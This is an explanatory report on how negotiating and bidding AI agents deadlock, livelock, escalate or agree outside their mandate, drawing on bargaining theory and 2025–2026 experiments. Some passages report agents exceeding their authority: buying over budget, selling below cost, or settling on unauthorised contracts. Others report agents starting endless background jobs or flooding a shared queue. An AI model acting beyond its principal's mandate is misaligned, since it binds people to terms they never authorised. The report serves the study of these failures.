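# Deadlock and runaway escalation in negotiating and bidding AI agents

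## What do negotiating and bidding agents do, and how can their interaction fail?

Negotiating and bidding agents are computer programs that bargain over terms or place bids for people and organisations. Simple ones have placed bids in online advertising auctions and reset prices in online shops for many years. Newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can haggle by email or phone. Two agents can each behave sensibly and their interaction can still fail. They may stall, raise prices or escalate hostilities without limit, or agree on something that none of the people behind them authorised.

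*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop. The language model plans what to do next, acts through its tools (sending an email, placing a bid), observes the result, and plans again. In a negotiation, the result is mostly the other side's reply, so two agents bargaining with each other form one larger loop in which each agent's output is the other's input.

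An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues define AI agents as systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of humans. An agent's mandate is what the principal has authorised it to do or agree to, including limits on price, scope and time. A mandate can be simple. In October 2026, Walmart announced tools that let shoppers authorise an AI agent, set a spending limit and require approval for each purchase, according to The Indian Express's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

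Mandates rarely capture everything the principal wants, though. In *Project Swap* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, agents running on its Claude models traded books on behalf of employees after a short chat with each about what they liked to read. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they did not know enough about their principals.

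### Bargaining and auctions

Suppose a seller will accept 60 or more for a used bicycle and a buyer will pay 80 or less. These limits are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than walk away. The prices between them make up the bargaining range, the terms that both prefer to no deal. At 70 each side gains 10, and at 78 the seller gains 18 and the buyer 2. The total gain is 20 at any price in the range, so haggling only determines how they split it. A negotiation that ends, or runs out of time, without a deal is an impasse, and here it would mean that the two sides forgo the gain of 20. If the buyer's limit were 50 instead, the bargaining range would be empty and an impasse would be the right result.

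If both sides told a trusted third party their limits, there would be little left to negotiate. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a demonstration by the technology company Cognizant in which each side privately gives its limit to a piece of ordinary code. If the seller's floor is above the buyer's ceiling, the code reports that no agreement is possible. Otherwise it picks the price that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For the bicycle, that means maximising (80 − price) × (price − 60), which gives 70. Most bargainers have no such go-between and hide their limits, because a seller who learns that the buyer will pay up to 80 will ask for 80. Each agent then has to guess the other's limit from its offers, and many of the failures start with this guessing.

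An interaction's protocol is its set of rules for who may act when, which moves are legal and when it ends. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) specify a negotiation protocol as a list of message types (such as offer, counter-offer, accept and reject), a turn order and a stopping condition. Two industry standards are also called protocols: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent find another and delegate to it or negotiate with it. These standards specify how messages are sent, but Albayaydh and Zhao point out that neither guarantees that a deal is efficient, or even that it leaves each side no worse off than no deal.

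An auction replaces haggling with competition among bidders. In an ascending auction, the price rises until one bidder remains. If one bidder values the bicycle at 80 and another at 60, the bidding stops a little above 60. A second-price auction reaches much the same result with sealed bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody can do better than to bid their true value. Albayaydh and Zhao ran a sealed-bid auction of this family 30 times with each of two language models. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most. One model bid its exact value in every trial, but despite the incentive to bid truthfully, the other did so in only 3.3% of trials, though its bids were usually close.

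In those auctions losers pay nothing, and a bidder who stops at its own valuation cannot lose money. An all-pay auction removes that protection because losers also pay what they bid. If a bidder has offered 50 for a prize worth 80 and a rival then bids 55, stopping means losing the 50. A bid of 60 therefore looks attractive, and the rival then faces the same calculation. The dollar auction is a well-known version.

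### Where such agents work in late 2026

Buying from suppliers is the best-documented use of negotiating agents. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that by 2023 Walmart was using a chatbot from Pactum to negotiate smaller equipment contracts. Pactum put the average saving at 3%, and roughly 75% of the suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now run AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms.

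Newer products work directly in a buyer's email, a task suited to language models. One, from the European company Duvo.ai, uses commodity, labour and transport costs to estimate what a retailer should pay for each product, then accepts or rejects the supplier's proposals. In Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026), Duvo.ai's chief executive warns against expecting full autonomy and says a person takes over when a supplier gets angry or turns down too many offers. The automation here is mostly on the buyer's side. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Could Make Net 30 Obsolete* (2026) suggests that agents on both sides may eventually bargain over when an invoice falls due.

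In freight, separate companies are building negotiating agents for brokers, who match goods with trucking firms, and for the trucking firms, called carriers. The startup Chain sells brokers an agent that negotiates rates by email and text within limits the broker sets and hands anything outside them to staff. In *AI booking agent aims to give freight brokers an 'Iron Man suit'*, from the trade publication FreightWaves, a Chain executive says carriers so far generally believe they are dealing with their usual broker. The rather promotional *Why the next generation of freight software will act, not just advise* says the dispatch firm Hey Bubba is building a voice agent to phone brokers and negotiate for truckers. If products like these start using the same channel, two agents could haggle without either firm knowing it.

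Much of the rest of freight automation quotes prices rather than bargaining over them. The large broker C.H. Robinson gets about 600,000 requests for truck rates a year in its main North American division and used to answer 60% to 65% of them. Its finance chief says in FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI?* that an agent now answers all of them, in 32 seconds each. C.H. Robinson also reports that its agents have given more than 80,000 sea and air cargo quotes to over 3,600 customers.

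In both advertising auctions and electricity markets, bidding software deals with other software, including that of rival bidders. When someone loads a web page, advertisers' software bids for the space and the platform's software picks the winner before the page appears. Services such as Google's Smart Bidding predict how likely a viewer is to buy and set the bid accordingly. Owners of large grid batteries use similar programs, such as Tesla's Autobidder, to forecast power prices and offer to charge or discharge. In Australia's main electricity market, this happens every five minutes. The bids generally come from forecasting and optimisation rather than from a language model.

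Retail pricing involves no negotiation, but sellers' programs still react to one another. Repricing tools on online marketplaces track competitors' prices and adjust their own, usually by fixed rules or statistical models. Retailers are also starting to use language-model agents. Modern Retail mentions that Relex Solutions, whose clients include Whole Foods and Sprouts, uses AI agents for price updates and promotions. The customer is still usually a person. Even Walmart's new arrangements for shopping agents don't allow haggling, since Exame's *US$ 5 trilhões em jogo* (2026) notes that agents see the same prices as human customers.

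Language models that negotiate today usually face a person, and when software negotiates with software, it is mostly older, numerical software. Reid and colleagues heard accounts consistent with this when they consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in 2026. Organisations had many agents but rarely connected them by design, and they tightly restricted the ones that deal with outsiders. Cognizant's engineers, writing in September, did not yet consider it practical to let agents negotiate binding prices for consumers, because people do not trust them to. Negotiation between language-model agents may become more common soon. More than 150 organisations have adopted A2A, by Albayaydh and Zhao's count. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other party, before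 it sends out its own agents to negotiate. For now, most of the evidence about language-model agents on both sides of a deal comes from experiments.

### Three ways to fail

The first failure is a lack of progress, and it takes two forms. In a deadlock, each agent waits for, or insists on, a move that the other will not make. For example, if the buyer and the seller each tell their agent never to name a price first, which is common advice, neither agent will ever name one. In a livelock, the agents keep acting or talking but make no progress. The buyer's agent might offer 65 and ask for something better than 75, while the seller's agent repeats 75 and asks for something better than 65, and after two hundred messages neither number has changed. An alarm that only checks for activity would not detect this.

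An agent that refuses a deal worse than no deal has not failed. If the buyer's limit is 50, its agent should walk away rather than close at 55. Economists call the underlying condition individual rationality, meaning that every party must value the outcome at least as highly as no deal. From outside, a justified refusal can look identical to a deadlock. Telling them apart requires knowing both sides' reservation values, and in a live negotiation usually nobody knows both. The share of talks that end in a deal is also a poor measure of an agent's quality, since an agent can reach 100% by accepting anything.

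Escalation is a sequence in which each agent's move gives the other reason to make a larger or more hostile one. Suppose two agents are negotiating the price of a bicycle that the buyer values at 80. The seller's agent treats a low offer as a tactic and responds by raising its price, while the buyer's agent responds to every raise by cutting its offer. If each move is 1.2 times the last, the seller's agent goes up by 5, the buyer's agent comes down by 6, and the seller's agent goes up by 7.2. Over one full round of reactions, the moves grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, which is called the loop gain. Ten rounds later, a single raise is about 190. If each move were instead 0.8 times the last, the loop gain would be 0.64 and the moves would become small within a few rounds. Threats and retaliation can build up in the same way, but they are harder to measure than prices.

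The remaining failure is an agreement outside the mandate. In the simplest case, a buyer's agent accepts a price above its limit, such as 85. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) lists concessions beyond an agent's authority among the risks of leaving a negotiation to language models, and describes the models as poorly suited to enforcing financial limits by themselves. An agreement can also fall outside the mandate when its price is acceptable. For example, the two agents might look for something to trade and settle on 75 per bicycle, with one delivered every month for two years. The price is inside the bargaining range and would pass any price check, but the buyer wanted one bicycle and the seller had only one to sell. Such agreements can have real consequences. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, where Claude agents traded belongings on behalf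 of 69 employees, the company promised to carry out whatever exchanges the agents agreed to.

### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Loop gain is the product of both agents' reaction factors, so testing one agent alone can't determine it. Suppose a seller's agent answers each move with one 1.5 times as large. If the buyer's agent has a factor of 0.5, the loop gain is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the moves shrink. If the buyer's agent has a factor of 0.9, the loop gain is 1.35 and prices run away, even though that agent answers every move with a smaller one and looks stable when tested alone. Single-agent tests can also miss deadlock. An agent with the rule "never name a price first" does well against any test script that opens with an offer, but two agents with that rule will each wait for the other to start.

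Experiments show the same thing in less artificial settings. In one run from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model started building a computer game together, and 18 of them gave their separate working copies of the code the same name. The name would have been fine if only one agent had chosen it. A study led by Jared Curhan of MIT, as described by PYMNTS, ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Opposing agents routinely walked away from one that was told to care only about winning, an instruction that might appeal to a principal who wants a tough bargainer.

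Reid and colleagues conclude that such failures cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so oversight has to cover the interacting system as a whole. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that evaluations may draw worrying behaviour out of a single agent but cannot show how a group will develop. Apart from some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, he found only one multi-agent evaluation in the reports that developers publish with new models, a simulated business contest called Vending Bench Arena.

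Breaches of a mandate are a partial exception. A tester can test a buyer's agent alone against a scripted hard sell and see whether it ever goes above 80. The two-year bicycle contract is harder to catch this way because it grew out of the exchange, without either agent setting out to propose it.

A dry run is a rehearsal in which agents negotiate or bid with one another, and their commitments are recorded but have no real effect. It is meant to reveal failures of the group as a whole before any principal's money or obligations depend on the result.

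## Why do agents block one another or repeat themselves without progress?

Suppose two retailers each need a truck and a warehouse slot for Friday, and only one of each is left. One retailer's agent has put a hold on the truck and is waiting for the slot, while the other's has put a hold on the slot and is waiting for the truck. Neither will release its hold, so both keep waiting. The same problem arose in operating systems in the 1960s, when programs began competing for tape drives.

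A deadlock of this kind requires four conditions, which computer scientists had worked out by the early 1970s:

1. Exclusive use: only one agent at a time can have the truck or the slot.
2. Holding while waiting: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
3. No forced release: nobody can take a hold away from an agent.
4. Circular wait: the first agent waits for the second, and the second waits for the first, perhaps through a chain of others.

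Removing any one of the conditions for deadlock prevents it. A booking platform could let every hold expire after ten minutes, which frees trucks and slots that agents have not released. Or it could sell trucks and slots only as a package, so that no agent holds one while waiting for the other.

Deadlocks in conversation fit the list more loosely. Two agents with the rule "never name a price first" hold nothing the other needs, but each waits for a message from the other, so the wait is still circular. A circular wait can also form around a forbidden step. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes sales talks in which the counterparty won't continue until the agent clicks a link or signs a non-disclosure agreement, both of which the agent's rules forbid. The agent declines politely, and the two sides keep exchanging messages without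 making progress.

### The dining philosophers

The standard illustration of deadlock comes from an exam exercise that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra set in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. Philosopher A sits between forks 1 and 2, B between 2 and 3, C between 3 and 4, D between 4 and 5, and E between 5 and 1. Each must pick up the left fork and then the right one.

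If all five get hungry at the same moment, each picks up the free fork on their left. A now has fork 1, B has fork 2, and so on round to E, who has fork 5. Then each reaches for the fork on their right. A needs fork 2 from B, B needs fork 3 from C, C needs fork 4 from D, D needs fork 5 from E, and E needs fork 1 from A. All four conditions for deadlock now hold, and nobody can eat.

The deadlock comes from symmetry rather than from any one philosopher's reasoning, since picking up a free fork is sensible. Philosophers who follow the same rule, see the same thing and act at the same moment will do the same thing at every step. If one of them ever held two forks, all five would, which would take ten forks when there are only five.

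One remedy is to require everyone to pick up the lower-numbered of their two forks first. For A, B, C and D this is still the left fork, but E must now start with fork 1. If A already has it, E waits without holding a fork, so D can pick up fork 5, eat, and put both forks down. C can then eat, and so on. This works for any number of resources. In a circular wait, everyone would hold a lower number than the one they were waiting for, so the numbers would have to rise all the way round the circle and return to the first number, which is impossible.

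The numbering makes E reach right first while the others reach left first. Telling E to do this without any numbering would work equally well, since one philosopher who reaches in a different order is enough to prevent the circle of waiting. For the two retailers, the equivalent would be a rule that everyone books the truck before the slot.

### Language models at the table

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language models play the dining philosophers in their benchmark, *DPBench*. At each step, an agent saw only its own two forks and could grab the left one, grab the right one, release what it held, or wait. After a meal, both forks went back on the table automatically. A run lasted at most 30 steps. Every agent was given an explanation of the problem and asked to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly.

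In one version, all the agents chose their moves at the same time. In the other, they took turns, and each saw the forks as the previous agent had left them. The table gives the share of five-philosopher runs that ended in deadlock, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. In the last row, each philosopher picked its moves at random.

| Player | Runs per version | All at once | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
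| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random moves | 30 | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

When all agents moved at once, four of the five models were clearly worse than random play at avoiding deadlock. The fifth, GPT-5.2, may have been no worse, since its interval overlaps with that of random play. Random players often avoid deadlock because they rarely all reach the same way, and one occasionally puts a fork down by chance. Despite their deadlocks, GPT-5.2's groups ate more, with 0.45 meals per step compared with 0.30 for random play.

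GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of runs of an earlier game with three philosophers, and a transcript shows why. On the fourth step, all three agents noted that a consistent order helps, so each picked up its right fork. The textbook solution also needs a consistent order, but it must be an order of the forks themselves. Having every agent start with its right fork is the symmetrical rule that produces the deadlock.

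Hasan and BusiReddyGari then let neighbouring agents exchange one message before acting. This barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most, and its deadlock rate was still 87%. For GPT-5.2, a single round of messages raised the rate from 25% to 65%. Its messages reached the neighbours one step late, when the sender had already moved, and its agents did what they had announced only 29% of the time. Giving Gemini's agents a memory of the last three or five steps made no detectable difference.

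Three rounds of discussion before each move reduced Gemini's deadlocks to zero in 20 runs. A prompt telling even-numbered philosophers to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left had the same effect. A prompt suggesting that they sometimes wait a turn or two before grabbing a fork also had no deadlocks in 20 runs, but it yielded 0.28 meals per step, compared with 0.73 for the ordering rule. Discussion was slower because it took four to five times as many model calls. With only 20 runs per condition, zero deadlocks is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

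Seating ten philosophers instead of five cut Gemini's deadlock rate to 10%, because a complete circle of ten is less likely to form by accident. Removing the goals from the prompt and leaving only the rules of the game raised the rate to 100%. Those runs still received a perfect score on the benchmark's fairness measure, because every philosopher had the same number of meals, zero.

### Waiting too long

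When agents took turns, Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck in 60% of runs and Grok 4.1 in 25%, although taking turns should be easier because each agent can see what the last one did. Random play never deadlocked under these conditions. According to the logs, Claude's agents spent about 36% of their moves waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini's. In the stuck runs, agents alternated between waiting and trying to pick up forks that weren't available. No agent held two forks, and none put one down. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count these runs as deadlocks because nothing progressed before time ran out, although the full circle of held forks never formed. They suspect that the two models wait by default when they take turns and that a prompt discouraging this would help, but they did not test one.

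This may be the more relevant result for bargaining. Agents that haggle by email mostly take turns, so they are unlikely to collide like five philosophers acting at the same time, but each can still wait for the other to take the next step. Collisions are a greater risk where several agents compete for the same truck or share the same files.

Programmers usually protect shared files and databases with locks, which let one program at a time make changes. Locks work poorly for language-model agents. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran groups of agents on ten tasks that required them to work on the same systems. With standard locking, the agents deadlocked 0.81 times per trial on average and finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one after another. A database program holds a lock for milliseconds, whereas an agent may hold one for minutes while the model generates text.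 Agents also tend to read, and therefore lock, far more than they need.

A database can break a deadlock by cancelling one of the programs, undoing its changes and freeing its locks, which removes the third condition. Lyu and colleagues point out that this often fails with agents because their actions have already taken effect outside the database. For example, nobody can unsend an email, and a supplier might not return a payment.

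### Livelock

Suppose any philosopher who can't get the second fork puts the first one down and tries again. Nobody holds a fork while waiting, so the classical deadlock can't happen. But five identical philosophers would all pick up their left forks, find the right ones missing, put the left ones down, and repeat this forever without eating.

In an example from Lyu and colleagues, one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. Both numbers start at 80. The first agent sets x to 40, and the second learns of the change and sets y to 20. The first agent's work is now out of date, so it sets x to 10, the second sets y to 5, and so on. Each repair is correct but creates work for the other agent. A fixed order removes the loop, as it did with the forks. If the first agent ranks ahead of the second, only the second is notified of the other's changes, so x ends at 40, y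 at 20, and both stop. With such an order and a way to undo misplaced changes, the agents in the ten shared tasks finished 1.4 times as fast as they would have working one at a time, with results nearly as good.

Agents sometimes repeat themselves because nobody has given them a reason to stop. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a handful of agents misbehave on a live server. One researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The February preprint reports that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). A later version reports that it lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents shut down their own scheduled relay jobs. The later version links to the chat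 logs, so the shorter figure is probably correct, and the nine-day figure is not good evidence that agents will talk for ever.

In the corrected story, nobody had given the two agents a goal or an endpoint, and during the hour they invented a project, a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also set up a background job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. In another attempt, a researcher asked Ash to keep updating a file and to watch whether it went stale. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. Ash's behavior depended largely on the wording of the task. When asked to keep checking for changes until there were none, it stopped after about three minutes.

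A more extreme case comes from Anthropic's study of multi-agent systems, in which agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Requesting more often makes sense for a single agent in a crowded queue, but when all the agents do it, the queue gets more crowded. Almost all the activity was wasted, though a few jobs did get through, so this wasn't a pure livelock.

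Groups of agents can also fail to make progress when their only task is to agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) had agents try to settle on a single number, with no stake in which one they chose. They often failed, especially in larger groups, mostly because they ran out of time or stopped converging rather than because they settled on a bad value. In other kinds of teamwork, however, settling too quickly may be the more common problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined records of agent teams and found 2,677 in which the group reached its decision in a flawed way, including 834 where it kept switching or splitting between answers and 1,913 where it agreed too early.

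### Why similar agents get stuck

Deadlock and livelock often both start when agents that reason alike make the same first move and get in each other's way. They deadlock if none of them then yields, and livelock if they all back off and try again in the same way. Copies of one language model are unusually prone to this. For example, 18 of Anthropic's 30 game-building agents chose the same name for their working copies.

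In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of a model to collect eight coloured balls in ten steps without exchanging messages. An agent got a ball only if the other agent didn't choose it in the same step. With the model's randomness switched off, the pair never finished. Both agents chose the same ball, noticed the collision, changed their choice in the same way and collided again. Naming one agent Leader and the other Follower made no difference, because the names don't determine which agent should take which ball.

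Switching the randomness back on helps, but only to a limited extent. Suppose both agents choose among the eight balls with the same probabilities. They collide least often when every ball is equally likely, and even then it happens one time in eight. To finish in four steps, the shortest possible time, they have to avoid a collision with eight balls left, then with six, four and two. Their chance of doing so is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 27%. This limit applies to any model, however capable, as long as both copies draw from the same probabilities.

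Using models from different companies reduces the similarity but doesn't remove it. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of different language models picked the same option much more often than the human benchmark of 14%. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments because they will have different histories and instructions. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

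### Is it the protocol or the model?

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the deadlocks come from the protocol around the model rather than from a lack of capability. Their best evidence is that the same model's deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero when they added one paragraph to its prompt. Other experiments support this conclusion. Yuan and colleagues gave their agents a procedure for working out which balls to divide and which share went with each role. Across three versions of the task, success rose from 41% to 99% without changing the model. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) tested groups that had to agree on a value even though some members were faulty. Prompts alone often failed in cases where theory guarantees that a reliable method exists. Passing the agents' proposals through a classical filtering algorithm restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every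 other.

But the claim is too strong. All five models in DPBench faced the same protocol, yet their deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90%. The remedies that eliminated deadlock were tested on only one model. The results from one prompt also weaken the claim. It contained no ordering rule and mainly asked each agent to predict its neighbours' moves before choosing, and this alone cut Gemini's deadlock rate to 5%. The model could evidently work out how to avoid deadlock, but didn't unless the prompt suggested it. A model that did this unprompted would depend less on the protocol.

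Newer models may already do so. All five models in DPBench date from 2025. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had each of 13 models play one-off games with copies of itself, without messages, telling it only that the other player was the same model. They scored each pair from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 for what game theory predicts when players can't coordinate. In games that reward choosing differently, several small open-weight models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. They caution that the two commercial models ran on different systems from the rest, so capability may not explain the whole gap. Because of the cost, they didn't test these two in games with four or more agents, where the smaller models did much worse.

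The choice of model also seems to matter in Anthropic's game-building experiment. It changed the results a great deal, whereas assigning the agents to specialised teams or making one of them chief executive changed them very little. In groups of 80, agents on Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code and completed few of them, while agents on newer models completed most of theirs. Some of the newer models did so largely by staying out of one another's files, which avoided conflict but involved little collaboration. Only Sonnet 5 combined a lot of shared work with a high completion rate.

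The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that a good rule can compensate for a model that coordinates badly, while without one the outcome depends heavily on the model. A rule is easy to add, so it makes sense to include one even with a capable model.

Setting a rule is harder between companies than inside one. Hasan and BusiReddyGari could put the same paragraph into every agent's prompt, but a buyer can't edit the prompt of the seller's agent. The marketplace, or a standard that both sides accept, would have to set a shared order or a set of turns. Sometimes one side can break a circle alone by having its agent behave differently. A buyer's agent that is willing to name the first price will never get stuck waiting for the seller to do it, though it may give away some bargaining power.

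## Why do agents fail to reach a deal that both sides would accept?

Bargainers usually hide their limits to get better terms. Economists proved in the 1980s that hidden limits can prevent deals both sides would accept, even when both bargainers are rational. Language-model agents lose deals for this reason too, and they lose others that rational bargainers would have closed.

### When both sides know everything

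Suppose both agents know that the seller of the bicycle will accept as little as 60 and the buyer will pay up to 80. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, treated such a negotiation as two players dividing a gain, which here is 20. One player proposes a split, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, they swap roles. In this example, the gain loses 10% of its value with each round of delay.

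A sensible proposer offers the other side exactly what it could get by rejecting, since a lower offer would fail and a higher one would give away more than necessary. A player who rejects becomes the next proposer, but the surplus is then worth only 0.9 times as much. If the proposer's share is x, the other side's share is therefore 0.9x, and x + 0.9x = 1 gives x ≈ 0.526. A seller who goes first asks for about 70.5, and the buyer accepts at once because rejecting would gain nothing.

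Fully rational players with full information can still take several rounds to agree. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) shows this by changing the game so that the players' income during a dispute depends on how they treat each other, as it might for a retailer and a supplier who keep trading while they argue over a new contract.

### When the limits are secret

Each agent usually knows only its own limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some deals that both sides would accept must then fail if the two limits are independent and nobody can be sure in advance that a deal is possible. This holds for any procedure, including haggling and sealed bids, as long as taking part is voluntary and no outsider subsidises the trade.

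The proof in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* by Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) calculates the cost of giving agents a reason to report their limits honestly. Suppose a platform asks both agents for their limits and arranges a sale whenever the buyer's is higher. An agent will misstate its limit in its own favor as long as the report affects its own price. To prevent this, the platform can charge the buyer the seller's limit and pay the seller the buyer's limit. For the bicycle, the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 80. Neither gains by lying, but the platform is 20 short. It could charge an entry fee, but a buyer with a very low limit almost never gets to trade and would refuse to pay, as would a seller with a very high one. Any other procedure that gives agents a reason to be honest and completes every worthwhile deal gives them the same expected gains, apart from a fixed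 fee, so it has the same shortfall.

An example from Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, shows how much goes missing. Each side submits one sealed offer. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise they walk away. Let both limits be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In the most efficient equilibrium, a seller with limit s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with limit b offers 2b/3 + 1/12. They trade when

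2b/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2s/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to b − s ≥ 1/4.

The buyer's limit exceeds the seller's in half of all pairs, but it exceeds it by the 1/4 needed for a trade in only 9/32 of all pairs. The other 7/32 could have traded at a profit but don't. These are the deals with the least to gain, so the pairs that do trade still collect 84% of the possible gains. No other procedure does better on average without a subsidy.

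The bicycle sale is one of the lost deals. On a price scale from 0 to 100, the seller would accept as little as 60 but asks for 65, and the buyer would pay up to 80 but offers 61.67, so they miss out on a combined gain of 20. The buyer was still right to bid low, because against sellers who inflate their asking prices like this, a bid of 61.67 earns this buyer about 15 on average, while an honest bid of 80 earns about 11.

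Once the offers are revealed, both sides can work out that a deal was possible. They would want to try again, but expecting a second attempt changes how they bid in the first. Ausubel and colleagues note that the theorem also covers prolonged bargaining, where the loss can be a delay.

Cognizant's arbiter has the same weakness. Agents privately report their limits to it, and it always sets the price at the midpoint, which is Chatterjee and Samuelson's rule. An agent that serves only its own principal would therefore do better to report a less generous limit than its real one.

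More competition reduces the share of gains lost. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers, that share is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number on each side. Hidden quality increases the losses. For example, say only the seller knows what the bicycle is worth to it, somewhere between 0 and 100, and the buyer always values the bicycle at 1.5 times that amount. At a price of 60, only sellers who value their bicycles at 60 or less will sell. Those bicycles are worth 30 on average to the sellers and 45 to the buyer, who would lose 15 on average. The buyer would expect a loss at every price, so nobody trades, even though both sides could gain from the sale of any of these bicycles.

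### Concession rules that block a deal

Most negotiating programs follow a concession strategy, a rule for when to lower their demands and by how much. Some hold out near their best terms, and others concede steadily as time passes. MiCRO, a simple strategy from 2022, concedes only in return for concessions from its opponent. It ranks all possible offers from best to worst for its own side and proposes the next one on the list only if the opponent has made at least as many different offers as it has. Otherwise it repeats one of its earlier offers. It accepts any offer at least as good as the worst one it would currently make.

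This protects an agent from a stubborn opponent, but it can also block a good deal. Suppose two MiCRO agents negotiate over the bicycle in whole numbers from 0 to 100. The seller starts at 100 and reaches its limit of 60 with its 41st offer. By then the buyer has risen from 0 to 40. The buyer then offers 41 and waits for a new offer that the seller cannot make. The buyer would have paid 80, but its rule does not let it concede more often than the seller.

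Negotiations among three agents can get stuck in another way. In the usual protocol, the agents take turns, each may accept the latest offer or make a new one, and a deal needs everyone's acceptance. In *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025) considered letting an agent concede whenever its most generous opponent had. However, two such agents would keep conceding while a stubborn third gave up nothing. The researchers therefore made each agent match the opponent that had made the fewest different offers, which causes the following deadlock.

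Suppose agents A and C have each made five different offers and B has made four.

1. A has made more offers than B, so it repeats an old one.
2. B may now make a new offer, but it prefers A's to the one it was about to make, so it accepts. Its count stays at four.
3. C rejects A's offer. It has also made more offers than B, so it repeats an old one.

The counts are still five, four and five when the turn returns to A, and the same steps can repeat until time runs out. B has cooperated, but the rule doesn't count its acceptance of a new offer as a concession. It should, because B has committed itself to terms it had not agreed to before. With this fix, B's count rises to five, and A and C can make new offers again.

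Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues tested the repaired version of MiCRO against three past winners of an annual competition for negotiating programs. MiCRO reached a deal in 92.6% of its negotiations and had the highest average score, 0.81 out of 1, although its lead over the runner-up was small. Atlas3 reached the most deals, at 99%, but had the lowest score, 0.76. Some of MiCRO's negotiations failed because it held out for better terms, which it got in the rest.

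### Buyers that will not walk away

Language models usually improvise their concessions. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate the prices of 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides had the retail price, but only the seller had the wholesale cost, and it was not supposed to sell for less. The buyer had one of five budgets: 20% above retail, retail, halfway between retail and wholesale, wholesale, or 20% below wholesale. At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both sides' limits, so the buyer's agent should have walked away.

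Zhu and colleagues counted a negotiation as deadlocked if it reached the 30-round limit without the buyer accepting or rejecting. Deadlock was most common among weaker buyer agents with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In the transcripts, some buyers kept pushing for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price.

Many of these deadlocks cost nobody a deal, because at the lowest budget there was no deal to make. What failed was the decision to stop. The set-up encouraged this, since only the buyer's reply could end the talks early and an extra round cost nothing. In Rubinstein's model, it is the cost of waiting that makes the players settle. (An October 2026 experiment on repetitive sales dialogues, which belongs with the controls for live agents, tested a way to recover from such loops.)

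Some agents made the opposite mistake and closed deals they should have refused. The table shows how often each model bought over budget or sold below cost.

| Model | Over budget as buyer | Below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
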